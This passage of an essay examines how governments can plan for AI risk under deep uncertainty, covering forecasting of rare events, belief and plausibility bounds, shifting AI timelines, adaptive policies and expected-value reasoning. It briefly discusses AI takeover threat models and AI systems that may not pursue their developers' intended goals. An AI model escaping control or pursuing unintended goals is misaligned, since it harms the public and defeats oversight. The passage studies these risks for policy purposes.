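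Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for a missing justification, at least for rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster would score higher under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

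Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. So researchers could test people's skill at forecasting rare events such as floods or coups, though they still couldn't show that it carries over to AI.

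Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone with only a vague range in mind may choose its upper end. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Leaving those reasons out is a poor way to estimate a risk, though the burden of proof may be a reasonable rule in politics. The tournament's forecasters did underestimate AI progress.

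Their advice to governments sounds a lot like Lempert's. They want policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk". But they reject restrictions on AI development, and they add that policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The staged policy in the invented example has the lowest expected loss at every probability from 6.7% to 60%, but it fails that test because it loses 5 in the benign future, where proceeding loses nothing. One reader replied under the essay that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and an analyst using Lempert's method would check both ends of the range.

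### What a number is good for

Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers use words instead, and that words are worse. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to introduce a test with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. Replacing the exact percentages with coarser ones that matched common phrases, including the seven categories that US intelligence agencies recommend, consistently reduced accuracy.

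So the exact numbers contained information that would have been lost in words. That may not be true of extinction, where a forecaster's 3% may be no more informative than "unlikely". But even inaccurate numbers can be useful. The concerned and skeptical groups in FRI's study could both have called an existential catastrophe by 2100 "unlikely", which would have hidden the fact that one group thought it more than 160 times as probable as the other. Lempert objects that a single figure hides disagreement, but readers can see the disagreement if the two groups' figures are reported side by side and not averaged. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he wants to track such forecasts over the years, as economists have tracked inflation expectations since the 1960s, so that people can see when opinion changes.

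A single number doesn't convey how much evidence lies behind it, as Alexander accepts. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. He thinks that anyone who cares about the difference can ask. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, wants forecasters to supply this information without being asked. They would give a precise figure together with its resilience, meaning how far they expect more evidence or thought to move it. "5%, but a month's work could easily take me to 1% or 15%" is more useful to an official than "roughly 5%".

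### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different way to show how much is unknown. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank, and to say how likely a star is.

One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. Two sides certainly don't have one, so at most four do, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who has to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. But that answer doesn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which comes entirely from the hidden sides.

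To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, Lohn would have an expert divide 100% among evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance gets a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Belief and plausibility are both 25% for the first expert, but 0.1% and 99.7% for the second.

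Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which a concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a skeptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups might see the same evidence for extinction, 0.05% on this scale. The skeptics would then be claiming a great deal of evidence against it (49.95%), and the concerned group hardly any (0.15%). In that case they should discuss what the skeptics think they know instead of arguing about how AI might kill everyone. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the two groups for these figures. Two more questions would have settled it.

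The method gets more complicated with several experts. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If both treat the rest as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If both treat the rest as evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief is about 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability when experts conflict. People also have less practice estimating belief and plausibility than estimating probabilities.

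Very wide bounds may do little to help an official decide. A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% don't rule out any of the three invented AI policies, whereas a probability of 25% selects staged development. The bounds usefully show that the 25% has almost no evidence behind it, but the official then needs some other rule for choosing, such as keeping the largest regret small. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high plausibilities might prompt more aggressive action. A high plausibility shouldn't be enough on its own, because any danger that nobody has studied has one.

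Lohn thinks policymakers can keep asking for probabilities but should also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. An adviser on the staged policy could therefore report that informed estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 run from about 0.1% to 20%, and that the policy is worth its cost if the probability is above 6.7%. The adviser could also report what evidence would move each group across that threshold. A storyline would show where the trigger to stop might fail.

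## How to use AI timelines and expected-value arguments

A government that adopts the staged policy also needs to know how long it has to set it up. It can estimate this from AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. These forecasts changed a lot in 2026.

### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timeline, had previously put the chance of such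 an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

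Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Forecasts have moved both earlier and later before. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, tracks the dates by which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each thought there was a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. They now define AGI as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

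| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, three months before the big revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

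FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%).

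The panel answered six months before METR's report and used its own definition of AGI, which includes a limit on running costs. But its short-range forecasts already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at just over three hours.

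### What a planner can learn from them

Suppose a ministry had scheduled an AI law for 2032, three years before Lifland's January 2026 median. Judging by the forecast he and his colleagues published in November, the law would probably come years too late. A ministry that had planned around Kokotajlo's median of 2027 would have seen it move to 2030 during 2025, and a finance minister might have cancelled the preparations shortly before the median moved earlier again.

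Neither ministry would have done better by ignoring forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected it to be slower. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Since most forecasts erred toward slower progress, a planner can prepare somewhat earlier than the median forecast suggests.

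Giving numbers also lets forecasters find out that they are wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised the figure to about 75%. Similarly, the 4% in their August model helped them see in November that something in the model needed fixing. If they had written only that AI might "soon" speed up research, they would have had no estimate to correct.

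Still, they became more confident just before their largest revision of the year, which is the kind of thing Lempert warns about. I would put more weight on a conclusion that holds across their methods than on any of the dates. Their extrapolations and model runs put the arrival of the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. By all of these estimates, a government that needs two years to prepare should start now. However, the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

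### RAND's thirty years

RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* treats AI risk as deeply uncertain. It also finds no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years, the period Congress told the government to assess. Lempert was one of several co-authors, so readers should not take this finding as his personal forecast.

Taken literally, the remark describes the state of the evidence and doesn't imply a probability. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 1% could accept it, and so could someone who puts it at 20%. RAND's team found little evidence about AI risk of any kind, so compelling evidence of a takeover would probably be missing whether or not a takeover was likely.

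An official setting a budget probably won't take the remark so literally. Anyone who drops preparations for a takeover because of it is acting as though the probability of a takeover were below the break-even point. A wide range of probabilities would have helped RAND's readers more, or an equally plain statement of whether there was compelling evidence that a takeover could *not* occur.

The evidence of 2026 undermines one possible reason for the remark, that the technology is too far off for officials to worry about the danger for a generation. A takeover would presumably need AI far more capable than the models of 2024, and forecasters now put such AI well within the 30 years, which end in 2054. Even the slower FRI panel's forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. These forecasts do not settle whether such AI would try to take over, or whether it could succeed.

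### Planning for several dates

For many preparations, the gap between the first clear warning and the event matters more than the date. Suppose a government needs two years to recruit and train AI inspectors, and a reliable warning comes one year before AI can replace human researchers. If the government waits for the warning, the inspectors start work a year late, whether that AI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2050. It should begin recruiting now and accept that the inspectors may have little to do for two decades. It can wait for the warning before doing anything that takes only a few days, such as ordering a company to suspend a training run.

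An adaptive policy sets out the signs and the responses in advance. The government's might look like this:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of progress at a leading company | Inspectors test new models before the company uses them for research |
| The company finishes new models faster than inspectors can test them | The company waits for the tests |
| Three years pass without further acceleration | The government cuts the number of inspectors |

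The first sign is close to one that Anthropic already uses. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. If informed people can disagree about a threshold this specific, a policy that relies on such signs should also name who decides when one has appeared.

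The other two signs reflect concerns in the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do and to test safeguards. The primer also gives reasons why progress might slow, and an adaptive policy needs a response to that too.

Governments have begun to plan for several AI futures, though not quite in Lempert's way. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for testing policies. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and most harms stay contained. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The office cites deep uncertainty and does not assess how likely each scenario is.

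These scenarios, published in June, remained useful after November's forecasts because one of them, "Take-Off", already covered those forecasts. But a department with time to prepare for only two of the five scenarios still needs some idea of which are likely. The office also overstates its case when it writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data". METR's data moved some timeline forecasts by years, even though it didn't resolve the uncertainty.

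For the first edition, the office took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The office therefore chose its futures before considering policies, whereas RDM starts from the policies. A policy could succeed in all five British scenarios and still fail in a combination that the experts did not choose.

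Frelinger and Mueller's RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), shares the aims of the robust policies in Lempert's work. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep its long-term options open. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their inspiration, however, is the way the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. That comparison may be a good one, and analysts could test it by using a simulation to find the futures in which "riding out" fails, for example if the danger comes from an American company's own AI.

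Lempert himself used scenarios for AI in his 2019 essay *Bezos World or Levelers*, where he asks whether people can choose between the two contrasting futures in the title. Naming a pair of futures can help people discuss what they want, which the 2025 workshop on hopeful futures also tried to do. But this exercise is much looser than the water study, and it is no substitute for finding out where a particular policy fails.

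### When the stakes are enormous

Some people think expected value makes most of this unnecessary. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a tiny cut in extinction risk outweighs most other good anyone could do. He supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes room for 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation. The figures are far larger if people settle space.

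Some philosophers reply that people who may never exist do not count in the same way as living people. But even someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic has trouble using it to choose a policy. Suppose a research programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, because research that makes AI safer may also speed up its development. The expected benefit is 2% of 100 million, or 2 million lives. If the chances are reversed, there is an expected loss of 2 million lives. I doubt anyone can tell 51% from 49% in a case like this.

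Bostrom himself describes a related problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a minute chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet.

The effect also appears with much smaller numbers. In the invented example with three AI policies, if the loss from proceeding in the dangerous future is 1,000 instead of 100 and everything else stays the same, proceeding and the staged policy have equal expected losses when 1,000*p* = 5 + 25*p*, so *p* = 5/975. The break-even probability falls from about 6.7% to about 0.5%. The person at 2%, who preferred proceeding before, now has an expected loss of 20 from proceeding and 5.5 from the staged policy, so they switch to the staged policy. Someone at 0.12%,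 the median of the skeptical group in FRI's study, would still proceed.

So the dispute has moved to whether the probability is nearer 0.1% or 1%, where people's judgements are even less reliable than between 1% and 10%. If the loss is 10,000, the break-even probability is about 0.05%, and the skeptics should support the staged policy too. The choice then depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the loss, and evidence about AI hardly matters.

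An unreliable trigger also does more harm when the stakes are higher. Suppose the trigger has a 5% chance of failing completely, in which case the staged policy loses as much as proceeding. The staged policy's expected loss in the dangerous future then rises from 30 to 78.5 (95% of 30 plus 5% of 1,000). Strict limits become the better choice when the probability of that future is above about 20%, rather than 60%. If the trigger has a 20% chance of failing, the threshold falls to about 7%.

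Minimizing the largest regret does not avoid this problem. With a 5% chance of failure, the staged policy's largest regret is 58.5, against 20 for strict limits, so the rule switches to strict limits whatever the value of *p*. When the stakes are this high, an adviser should probably spend less time on *p* and more on how the trigger might fail, since people can at least rehearse a shutdown.

### What to spend, and whether to wait

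In *Embedding (Some) Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014), Lempert wants to keep part of benefit-cost analysis, which adds up a policy's costs and benefits in a common unit, usually money. He objects to ranking policies by a single net benefit when people disagree about probabilities and about what the outcomes are worth. He would rather have analysts estimate costs and benefits across many futures, as in RDM.

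Robustness works well as a test when one agency is choosing among plans for the same water supply. It is less help to a finance ministry, which has to compare unlike risks because money spent on one is not available for another. Suppose the ministry can fund either a vaccine programme or AI inspectors, and both do acceptably well in every future tested. The ministry can't tell from robustness alone which to fund or how much to spend.

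Expected value at least shows what the ministry would have to believe to justify funding the inspectors. Suppose the vaccine programme would save 2,000 lives in expectation, and the AI catastrophe in question would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. The ministry should then fund the inspectors if they reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 in a million (2,000 divided by 800 million). Suppose also that inspectors would prevent one such catastrophe in a thousand. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, they reduce it by 10 in a million and the ministry should fund them, but if the chance is 0.1%, they reduce it by only 1 in a million and it should fund the vaccines. This calculation counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

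The answer still depends on a guess, as Lempert would point out. But the ministry will divide its budget somehow, and a break-even figure lets other people challenge the division. The case for expected value seems strongest to me here, and it doesn't require the ministry to settle on one best estimate. The ministry can do the calculation at 0.1%, 1% and 10% and publish all three results.

Deep uncertainty alone doesn't justify a government either waiting for better evidence or pausing AI development. Waiting does badly if the danger arrives before the evidence, while a pause does badly if AI turns out to be benign and sick people wait longer for treatments it would have helped find. RAND's 2024 assessment lists a pause until safety protocols are in place as one way to make a catastrophe less likely, along with milder options such as keeping the ability to roll back an AI system.

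Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to make it pursue the goals the companies intend. Frelinger and Mueller offer a strategy that does not restrict the pace of AI development. A government choosing between these strategies needs to ask whether companies could control such a system and whether China would slow down too.
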